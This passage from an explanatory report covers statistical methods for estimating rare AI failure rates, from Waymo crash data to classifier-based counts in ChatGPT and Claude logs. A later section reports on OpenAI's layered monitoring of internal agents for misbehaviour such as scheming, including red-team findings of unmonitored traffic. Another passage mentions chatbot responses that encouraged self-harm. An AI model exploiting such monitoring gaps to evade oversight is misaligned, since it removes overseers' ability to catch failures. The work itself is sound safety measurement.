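By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure at least once. With 100,000 sessions, the chance is 63 percent.

The rule of three assumes that any failure would have been noticed. If a detector catches only half of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 sessions with no detected failures doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that the sessions resemble real use, so 10,000 runs of one prompt provide very little evidence about how often the system fails on other requests.

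### Waymo's crash rate

Self-driving cars probably have the best public failure data of any AI system. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes its mileage. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with these rates per million miles:

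| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. Given the interval for a count of 3, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time. If two of the unknowns were also serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 91 percent.

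#### How Waymo built the benchmark

Waymo calculated a human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it then weighted that rate by where its own cars drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, used the same general approach.

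People do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divided the reported human injury rate by 0.68, which raised it by 47 percent. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is a national figure with no confidence interval, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit particular cities, but Waymo's rate is clearly lower with or without it. Waymo did not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage in those comparisons.

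A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as other vehicles look about 75 percent worse.

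#### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, accounted for unreported crashes by adjusting the companies' figures instead of the human ones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22 percent of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 met that standard. Of the crashes that met it, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

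The city results agree less well. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. On its page, Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two sources count different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy streets may explain some of the gap. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rate is slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. The percentage for a city therefore depends heavily on the estimated crash rate of its human drivers.

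#### What critics dispute

Zipper (2026) made the sceptical case in the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the evidence shows an 80 to 90 percent lower risk of serious crashes. On injuries, The Argument has a much stronger case than Zipper, because two groups using different methods found reductions of about 80 percent.

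Death rates are harder to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven further than that, but its mileage would produce only 3.6 deaths at the national rate, so even one death would make the comparison inconclusive. Waymo's table counts deaths only together with serious injuries. The national rate also includes rural highways, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

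Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Someone was injured in 66 percent of the human-driven crashes in the comparison and 28 percent of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when passengers were aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between the human and driverless figures. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.0, the reduction would be 72 percent. This matters mainly for measuring how well the software drives, since an empty car does spare people from injury.

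The choice of human drivers seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

The 2026 paper reports reductions of 88 percent for property damage and 92 percent for bodily injury compared with all drivers, and of 86 and 90 percent compared with drivers of the newest cars.

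Crash rates per mile also don't account for changes in how many miles cars travel. Zipper told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or give up public transport, so crashes could rise even if each mile is safer. At IIHS's rates, robotaxis would have to drive about three times as many miles as the cars they replaced before total crashes returned to the old level. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, add in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

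These results apply only to Waymo. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and IIHS says that without it nobody can know how often the other fleets crash. Jang's study does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two are equally common. This method can show how crashes differ, but a fleet with a favorable mix of crash types could still crash too often.

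### Estimating a rate from partial sources

For most AI failures, nobody publishes exposure data comparable to Waymo's mileage. Mengesha and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for harm and exposure separately, in four tiers. In tier 1, the analyst reads a number directly from an authoritative source. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources into an estimate, and in tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The weaker of the harm and exposure grades determines the confidence in the result.

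Their self-driving example has tier 1 evidence for harm and tier 2 for exposure. NHTSA recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. However, IIHS notes that amended reporting rules took effect in 2025 and no longer required companies to log some minor incidents. Part of the fall could therefore come from the new rules, even though the crash counts have the highest grade of evidence.

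No estimate was given for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition because the possible number spanned about four orders of magnitude. Campaigners had documented only a handful of cases a year, federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches, and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

The group's main case concerns American users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A harmful response is one that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them, so the totals below count conversations, and most may have led to no injury. The estimate has four steps:

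1. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of the market and for the 18 percent of its users who are American gives 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. Applying OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
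3. OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult self-harm conversations suggest that 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.
4. Multiplying steps 2 and 3 month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 percent. Counting news stories would have shown a sixfold increase instead, since matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12.

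The 0.15 percent in step 2 looks like the weakest assumption. OpenAI published it once, in October 2025, for its own users, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every provider in both years. It greatly affects the totals but has almost no effect on the trend in harm per conversation, because it multiplies both harm and exposure. If the true share in 2024 had been half as large, exposure would have grown sixfold and harm 3.3-fold, but the harmful share would still have fallen from 60 to 33 percent.

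The improvement comes entirely from step 3. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the improvement in ordinary ones could be larger or smaller. OpenAI also gave no results for models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Other companies may not have improved at the same pace. If they handled 40 percent of conversations in 2025 and still gave harmful responses 60 percent of the time, the overall share would be 44 percent and the total about 5.3 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen by about a quarter. Even if the average fell, harm could have risen among teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known deaths and often use companion apps that OpenAI's tests did not cover.

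#### What the probabilities mean

Mengesha and colleagues assigned each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They then used a computer to draw many random values for the estimates and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6 percent were mitigating (more exposure, less harm per conversation), 9.8 percent were escalating (more exposure, more harm per conversation) and 31.6 percent were unclassifiable.

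About 82 percent of draws come out as mitigating, 14 percent as escalating and 4 percent as too close to call. The published figures are lower because a further step shrinks the classified share when the draws disagree about direction. Here that share shrinks to roughly 68 percent (82 minus 14), and the rest becomes "unclassifiable". The 58.6 percent is therefore a deliberately cautious score. Under the group's assumptions, the probability that harm per conversation fell is above 80 percent.

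The group also drew the errors in harm and exposure independently, although it calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both and mostly cancel in the rate, so the method overstates the uncertainty in this respect. But the uncertainty factors are rough judgements, and random draws cannot test whether OpenAI's difficult conversations resemble real ones.

### Dividing an incident index by usage

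Trout and colleagues tried to calculate a rate of incidents per unit of use for frontier AI as a whole, similar to road deaths per mile. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the many co-authors include insurers and employees of AI companies. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible: records in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The companies' disclosures cover things such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, tokens (the units of text that models process), and business spending on access to models. Business spending has double weight.

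From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent. When Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed, it fell in 44 of 45 versions. They attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

This test shows that no single series produced the result, but it cannot detect a bias that several series share. The ratio would fall by the same amount if AI failed as often as before but people recorded a fifth as many of the failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as failures become less newsworthy. The database's human editors could hardly have processed 20 times as many incidents anyway.

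Other biases push the ratio up. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and a banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented. The usage index is also flawed, because reasoning models use far more tokens for the same question and Google's token count includes AI answers in web search results. The index has only three annual points and mixes different kinds of events, so it is fairly good evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents but weak evidence that AI became more reliable.

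The result also depends on which series the analyst pairs. The ratio of public incidents to business spending, which grew 25-fold, fell to 8.7 percent of its 2023 value. The ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions to ChatGPT messages fell to 87.5 percent of its 2024 value, though over one year instead of two. The second ratio is closer to a true rate because both numbers come from the same company. But moderation actions depend on what users attempt and how hard OpenAI looks for violations, so this ratio could rise even if ChatGPT made fewer mistakes.

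## Estimating a rare failure from company logs

Even a provider that stores every conversation cannot have people read millions of them a day. Providers therefore use a classifier, usually a language model with written instructions on what to look for, and count the conversations it flags. Epidemiologists would call this a screening test, and they have long known that such tests give misleading totals when the condition is rare.

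### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1 percent of conversations. The classifier flags 90 percent of true failures (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.5 percent of the other conversations unflagged (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 failures and 4,995 of the 999,000 conversations without one. Of these 5,895 flagged conversations, 15 percent would be true failures. Reporting the flagged total as the number of failures would overstate it almost sixfold.

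Epidemiologists call the 15 percent the positive predictive value of the test, and machine-learning researchers call it precision. It depends heavily on how common the failure is, as the same classifier shows when it reads a million conversations of different kinds:

| True share with the failure | True failures flagged | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180,000 | 4,000 | 98% |
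| 1% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 5,000 | 2% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also makes the medical comparison, noting in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

False alarms distort trends as well as totals. If the true failure rate halved, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the number of flags would fall by only 8 percent, because nearly all the false alarms would remain. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, the number of flags would rise by 17 percent with no change in the failures. For a classifier that looks for talk of suicide, a rise like that could come from schools teaching *Romeo and Juliet*.

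### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can remove their effect. The share of conversations that the classifier flags, f, has two parts, the true failures it catches and the false alarms:

f = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Here π is the true share of conversations with the failure, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

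π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, f is 0.005895. The numerator is 0.005895 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.000895 and the denominator is 0.895. Dividing them gives 0.1 percent, the correct rate.

But the analyst has to get the specificity almost exactly right. Throughout the next table, the true share is 0.1 percent, and the analyst assumes 90 percent sensitivity and 99.5 percent specificity.

| Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Flagged per million | Corrected estimate |
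|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 5,895 | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 5,795 | 0.09% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 6,894 | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 4,896 | −0.01% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity matters little here, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. False alarms outnumber true failures by more than five to one, so a small proportional error in the number of false alarms causes a large proportional error in the estimated number of failures.

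Measuring specificity precisely enough to estimate a rare failure rate takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose people have checked 10,000 conversations that contain no failure, and the classifier flagged 50 of them. Its specificity is then 99.5 percent, give or take 0.14 percentage points. Ignoring this uncertainty would give an interval for the failure rate of about 0.08 to 0.12 percent, but including it would widen the interval to between zero and about 0.25 percent. To estimate the failure rate to within half of its true value, the provider would need roughly 95,000 checked conversations.

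Researchers who use language models as judges have the same problem, and some have begun to use the same solution. Chungpa Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to these judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They noted that few people correct for a judge's errors, and that existing corrections usually treat the error rates as exactly known. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the judged sample and the human-labelled sample used to measure the judge. They also show how to decide how many good and bad examples people should label. When a failure is rare, nearly all the labels should go to conversations without it, because the estimate's error depends mainly on the judge's specificity.

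### Having people read a sample

A cheaper way to use human reviewers is to have them read random samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations in the logs under study. The flagged sample gives the predictive value directly, without needing the specificity, and the unflagged sample gives the rate of missed failures.

In a random 600 of the 5,895 flagged conversations, reviewers would find about 92 true failures, which gives an estimate of 900 among all the flagged ones, give or take 170. Failures are much harder to estimate in the unflagged logs, where the 100 missed failures are spread among 994,105 conversations. Reviewers who read 600 of those will almost certainly find no failures, and by the rule of three there could still be nearly 5,000 among the rest. Many published checks of classifiers don't sample the unflagged logs and report only how many flags were correct.

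Dividing the unflagged logs further by classifier score helps, where the classifier produces one, as most do. Conversations that score just below the threshold are more likely to contain failures than the rest of the unflagged logs. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed failures are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 reviews, with the reviews divided among the groups to minimize the error.

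| Where the 10,000 reviews go | Typical error in the estimate of 1,000 failures |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in the logs, at random | ± 316 |
| 1,750 flagged, 8,250 unflagged | ± 121 |
| 2,720 flagged, 1,620 near misses, 5,660 others | ± 78 |

A purely random sample would need to be about 16 times as large to match the third design's typical error, though that measure makes the design look somewhat better than it is. Reviewers will usually find no failures in the 5,660 low-scoring conversations they read, but on that evidence alone there could be another 500 or so among the low-scoring conversations they didn't read. To rule those out, an analyst has to read more low-scoring conversations or trust the classifier's scores.

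Reviewers also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, their false positives distort the estimate as much as the classifier's do. If reviewers wrongly report a failure in one of every 1,000 clean conversations, a million unflagged conversations containing 100 failures will appear to contain about 1,100. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure reported in the unflagged conversations.

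OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating whether ChatGPT had responded well to people in distress. If two raters err independently and equally often, 74 percent agreement means each is right about 85 percent of the time. Those responses were difficult to rate, and clinicians probably agree more often on whether a user mentioned suicide at all, but a provider still cannot treat one clinician's opinion as the truth.

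### What OpenAI has published about ChatGPT

The best-known estimates from company logs are the ones that OpenAI gave in October 2025 for ChatGPT's users and messages:

| Condition | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

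These figures measure exposure, since they cover users in distress whether or not ChatGPT responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues assume 850 million weekly users for the end of 2025, so 0.15 percent is nearly 1.3 million people a week.

The two columns do not always use the same case definition. For suicide, the user figure includes only explicit indicators, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. Some users also belong in more than one row, so the share of users with at least one of the three conditions could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.37 percent.

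OpenAI produced the figures by comparing real traffic with detailed written guides to each condition. It did not publish the sample size or the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. It warned that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly, that the estimates might change materially, and that later ones may not be comparable. It also said that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

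OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the 0.15 percent for such errors. If the figure is simply the share of users its system flagged, the true share could be much higher or lower. With no false alarms and a sensitivity of 50 percent, the true share would be 0.3 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and false alarms for one user in 1,000, it would be 0.056 percent. The false-alarm rate cannot have been much above 0.15 percent, since false alarms are part of the flagged total, but the estimates from these two fairly ordinary classifiers still differ about fivefold.

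Classifier errors matter more when counting users than when counting conversations, because each conversation is another chance for a false alarm. Even an excellent classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would have a 0.3 percent chance of wrongly flagging someone who has 30 conversations a week, twice the published figure of 0.15 percent. Heavy users may well be overrepresented among those flagged for this reason alone.

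#### Whether the responses improved

OpenAI's estimates of change are more informative about failures. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in real conversations about self-harm. If the classifier made the same errors on both versions, false alarms would add a similar amount to the rate before and after the update and, if anything, make the reduction look too small. OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to grade it, so the estimate measures improvement by OpenAI's own definition of a good response.

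The post also allows a comparison between real traffic and tests made of difficult conversations, both relative to the previous version of GPT-5.

| Topic | Poor responses in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

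For self-harm, the two agree closely. This gives some support to the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, which relied on OpenAI's tests, but only for the last step in their series, from late summer to October 2025. For the other two topics, the tests overstated the improvement. OpenAI did not publish the failure rate in real traffic for any of the three topics, so the number of poor responses remains unknown.

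#### Judges that look for any kind of failure

OpenAI has also used language models to search its logs for failures it had not defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that starts with conversations in which the user's mood worsened. A reasoning model then looks for anything ChatGPT did wrong that could explain the change. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in such conversations as in others.

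A doubled risk helps find examples but does little to improve an estimate of the rate. Stratified sampling was worthwhile in the earlier example because a flagged conversation was about 1,500 times as likely to contain a failure as an unflagged one.

Sheahan tested several judges on conversations that people had labelled, and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5 scored higher than OpenAI's older reasoning models. The test set deliberately contained a higher proportion of failures than real traffic. This is sensible for comparing judges, but the scores don't apply to the logs. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.5 percent specificity has an F1 score of 0.94 when a fifth of the conversations contain failures, but only 0.26 when one in 1,000 does. Sheahan does not estimate how common the failures are.

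### Anthropic's studies of Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 study *Who's in Charge?* covered about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude classified the conversations by their potential to distort what a user believes, values or does. The potential was severe in roughly one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

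The researchers checked their classifiers against human labels, which is more than OpenAI reported for its weekly figures, but a rate of one in 6,000 is still very hard to validate. If the classifier wrongly labeled one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about 60 percent of the conversations it labeled severe. A test on 500 ordinary conversations with no mistakes would only show that the false-alarm rate was probably below 0.6 percent, which is about 60 times the error rate in this example. The study also measures only the potential for harm, since a log rarely shows whether the user's beliefs or actions changed.

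In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar study of agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Claude classified nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and labeled 0.8 percent of them irreversible. Users presumably wanted most of these irreversible actions, so 0.8 percent is not the rate of permanent damage. Someone estimating that rate could use irreversible actions as the denominator instead of all actions.

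### Monitoring a company's own agents

Companies know more about the agents their own staff use than about their customers' agents, and they face fewer privacy constraints on reading the logs. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were provoking the agents as a test. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each appeared in less than 1 percent of traffic.

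If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. The false-alarm rate at that level must have been even lower, and far lower than in the invented example, so almost all the uncertainty is about the monitor's sensitivity. With no top-level alerts in 20 million runs, the rule of three puts the rate of *detected* cases below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the monitor catches one such case in ten, the limit on actual cases is about 1.5 in a million. OpenAI could not yet measure how many failures the monitor missed in real traffic.

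One encouraging piece of evidence is that the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported independently, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With 20 reports, the monitor's sensitivity to that kind of incident is probably at least 86 percent, and with 5, it is probably at least 55 percent. Incidents that employees notice are also likely to be easier for a monitor to detect than covert failures, which employees by definition miss.

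#### Several layers of monitors

By October the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the automated layers as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Activation probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal numerical state as input while it works, so they need little computation and can run on a great deal of traffic.

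A standard way to raise a low predictive value is to screen runs in layers, with each layer examining only the runs that the previous one flagged. Suppose the first of three layers flags 5 percent of the runs without the failure, and the second and third each flag 10 percent of the failure-free runs that reach them. All three layers then flag only one failure-free run in 2,000. If each layer also catches 90 percent of the true failures that reach it, the predictive value for a failure present in 0.1 percent of runs rises to about 59 percent. However, the three layers together catch only 73 percent of true failures, and a failure that the first layer misses never reaches the more capable layers after it. These figures assume that the layers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if all the layers rely on similar models.

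OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat it), and audits of current internal traffic. The audits matter most for estimating a failure rate, provided they include runs that no layer flagged. Recorded incidents can only test how well the monitors catch failures that somebody has already found, and a simulated attack may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing as one of the company's methods.

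A classifier may also have no sensitivity to a failure that its designers did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and began monitoring whole runs before restoring it. Failures per run from such a model are hard to compare with failures per message from an ordinary chatbot.

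#### How much of the traffic the monitors see

A monitor's sensitivity over all traffic is its sensitivity on the traffic it covers, multiplied by the share of failures that occur in that traffic. In March, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding activity was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. In a three-week exercise that summer for the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, Rein and Kaufman found gaps in the monitoring system's coverage as of 21 July (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

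*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2 percent of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75 to 94 percent for internal agents that used the company's more general programming interface with its stronger models. The second estimate has substantial uncertainty in both directions. The Codex figure is the closer match to the March claim, but it leaves at least eight times as much unmonitored as that claim does, though the two may not count quite the same activity.

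A monitoring gap of 0.8 percent would barely affect an estimated failure rate unless failures were heavily concentrated in it. With a gap of 6 to 25 percent, the overall rate would be 1.5 to 3.3 times the monitored rate if failures were ten times as common in the unmonitored traffic. Unusual set-ups are the most likely to escape a standard monitor, and agents may also behave unusually in them, so there is no good reason to assume that failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. OpenAI has since extended its coverage, and now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

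### What the logs leave out

Logs end when the user leaves, so they can miss failures that the user discovers later. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The macro deleted entire rows, and the user ran it, lost everything, and came back to complain. Without the complaint, the log would have shown only a request and plausible code. If only a third of such users come back, even a perfect reader of the logs will miss two thirds of the cases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, so finding them depends on reports from the people affected.

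Often the provider has no log. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer sees neither the failures nor the amount of use. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not retain their data. These customers' own logs may record what happened, but the evidence of one incident can be spread among a model developer, a cloud company and the firm that built the product. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of these sees every sign of harm.

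Even stored conversations may be off limits for research. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Users who refuse may well discuss more sensitive things. If 30 percent of conversations are unavailable and failures are three times as common in them, a failure rate of 0.1 percent in the readable logs corresponds to a true rate of 0.16 percent. Weighting the sample by country or account type would correct for some of this bias, but not for differences in what people talk about.

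Privacy also limits the human review that the corrections depend on. In the second sampling design above, staff would read 8,250 private conversations that no classifier had flagged, and could expect to find at most one failure. Removing names only partly protects users. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. A provider could ask some users for permission to read their conversations, but the sample would then consist of volunteers. It could also have a language model do all the reading, which would protect users better but leave the failures the model missed uncounted.

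## Correcting for unreported and late-reported failures

People outside a company usually cannot sample its logs, so they must start from the failures in public records and estimate how many are missing. Epidemiologists do this in two main ways. They measure how many cases are lost at each step before reaching a record, or they compare two incomplete records to estimate how many cases both missed. They also correct recent counts for reports that have not yet arrived.

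### The surveillance pyramid

Health agencies often draw reporting as a pyramid, with everyone who falls ill at the base and the officially counted cases at the tip. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, five things had to happen before a patient entered CDC's count. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) uses mainly surveys and studies of local outbreaks to estimate how often each one happened for patients who were not hospitalized.

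| Step | Share of cases that passed it |
|---|---|
| The patient sought medical care | 42–58% |
| The doctor took a specimen | 19–34% |
| The specimen went for confirmatory testing | 20–30% until 12 May, 5–15% afterwards |
| The test detected the virus | 90–100% |
| The result reached CDC | 95–100% (assumed) |

Multiplying the midpoints for the first weeks gives 0.50 × 0.265 × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.975, or about 3.1 percent, so each reported case represented about 33 illnesses. This ratio is called the multiplier. In May, overloaded laboratories began to concentrate on hospital patients, and the multiplier for everyone else rose to 84. By 23 July, CDC had 43,677 confirmed cases. The model's estimate of the true number was about 3 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 5.7 million.

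The multiplier was only 2.7 for hospital patients. Multipliers for food poisoning are also lower when the illness is more severe. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) multiplied confirmed infections by 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, which puts most of its victims in hospital, and by 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, which usually doesn't. A single multiplier for all AI failures would make little sense, because underreporting would vary with severity there too.

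Researchers can check a multiplier against data that don't depend on cases being reported. In *Prevalence of Seropositivity to Pandemic Influenza A/H1N1 Virus in the United States*, Reed, Katz and colleagues (2012) tested 2,759 blood specimens for antibodies. Laboratories had received the specimens for routine screening, so the sample could include infected people who had never seen a doctor about influenza. The researchers had to correct for older antibodies, vaccination and errors in the test. The closest equivalent for AI is a random sample of logs or a survey of users.

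### Where AI failures drop out

An AI failure also has to pass several steps before it appears in a public database. The shares in this table are invented:

| Step | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| A failure occurs | | 100,000 |
| Somebody notices it | 40% | 40,000 |
| That person attributes it to AI | 70% | 28,000 |
| They tell a company, a regulator, a journalist or the public | 20% | 5,600 |
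| A news outlet publishes the story | 2% | 112 |
| An editor or a program enters it in a database | 50% | 56 |

Here each record represents about 1,800 failures. If each of the five shares could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by a factor of almost five in either direction. The 56 records could then represent between about 21,000 and 470,000 failures. The influenza estimate was uncertain by a factor of less than two, because most of its shares came from surveys or experiments.

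The figures available for AI cover only parts of this chain. The 38.3 percent of detected cloud-service incidents that people reported cannot go into the table because it leaves out undetected incidents. The estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported cannot go in either, because it concerns human drivers.

How likely a failure is to be reported probably depends on who was harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which students in Spain used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so they would not have seen a complaint button inside it. Attributing harm to an AI system is even harder for a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software read the application.

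The last step, from news story to database record, depends on a fairly small group of people, at least for the AI Incident Database (AIID). Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to it, of which 123 named contributors made 4,932. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the most active submitters are current or former AIID editors. This step would be the easiest to measure, because a researcher could draw a random sample of news stories about AI failures and check how many have a record.

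### Estimating what two lists both missed

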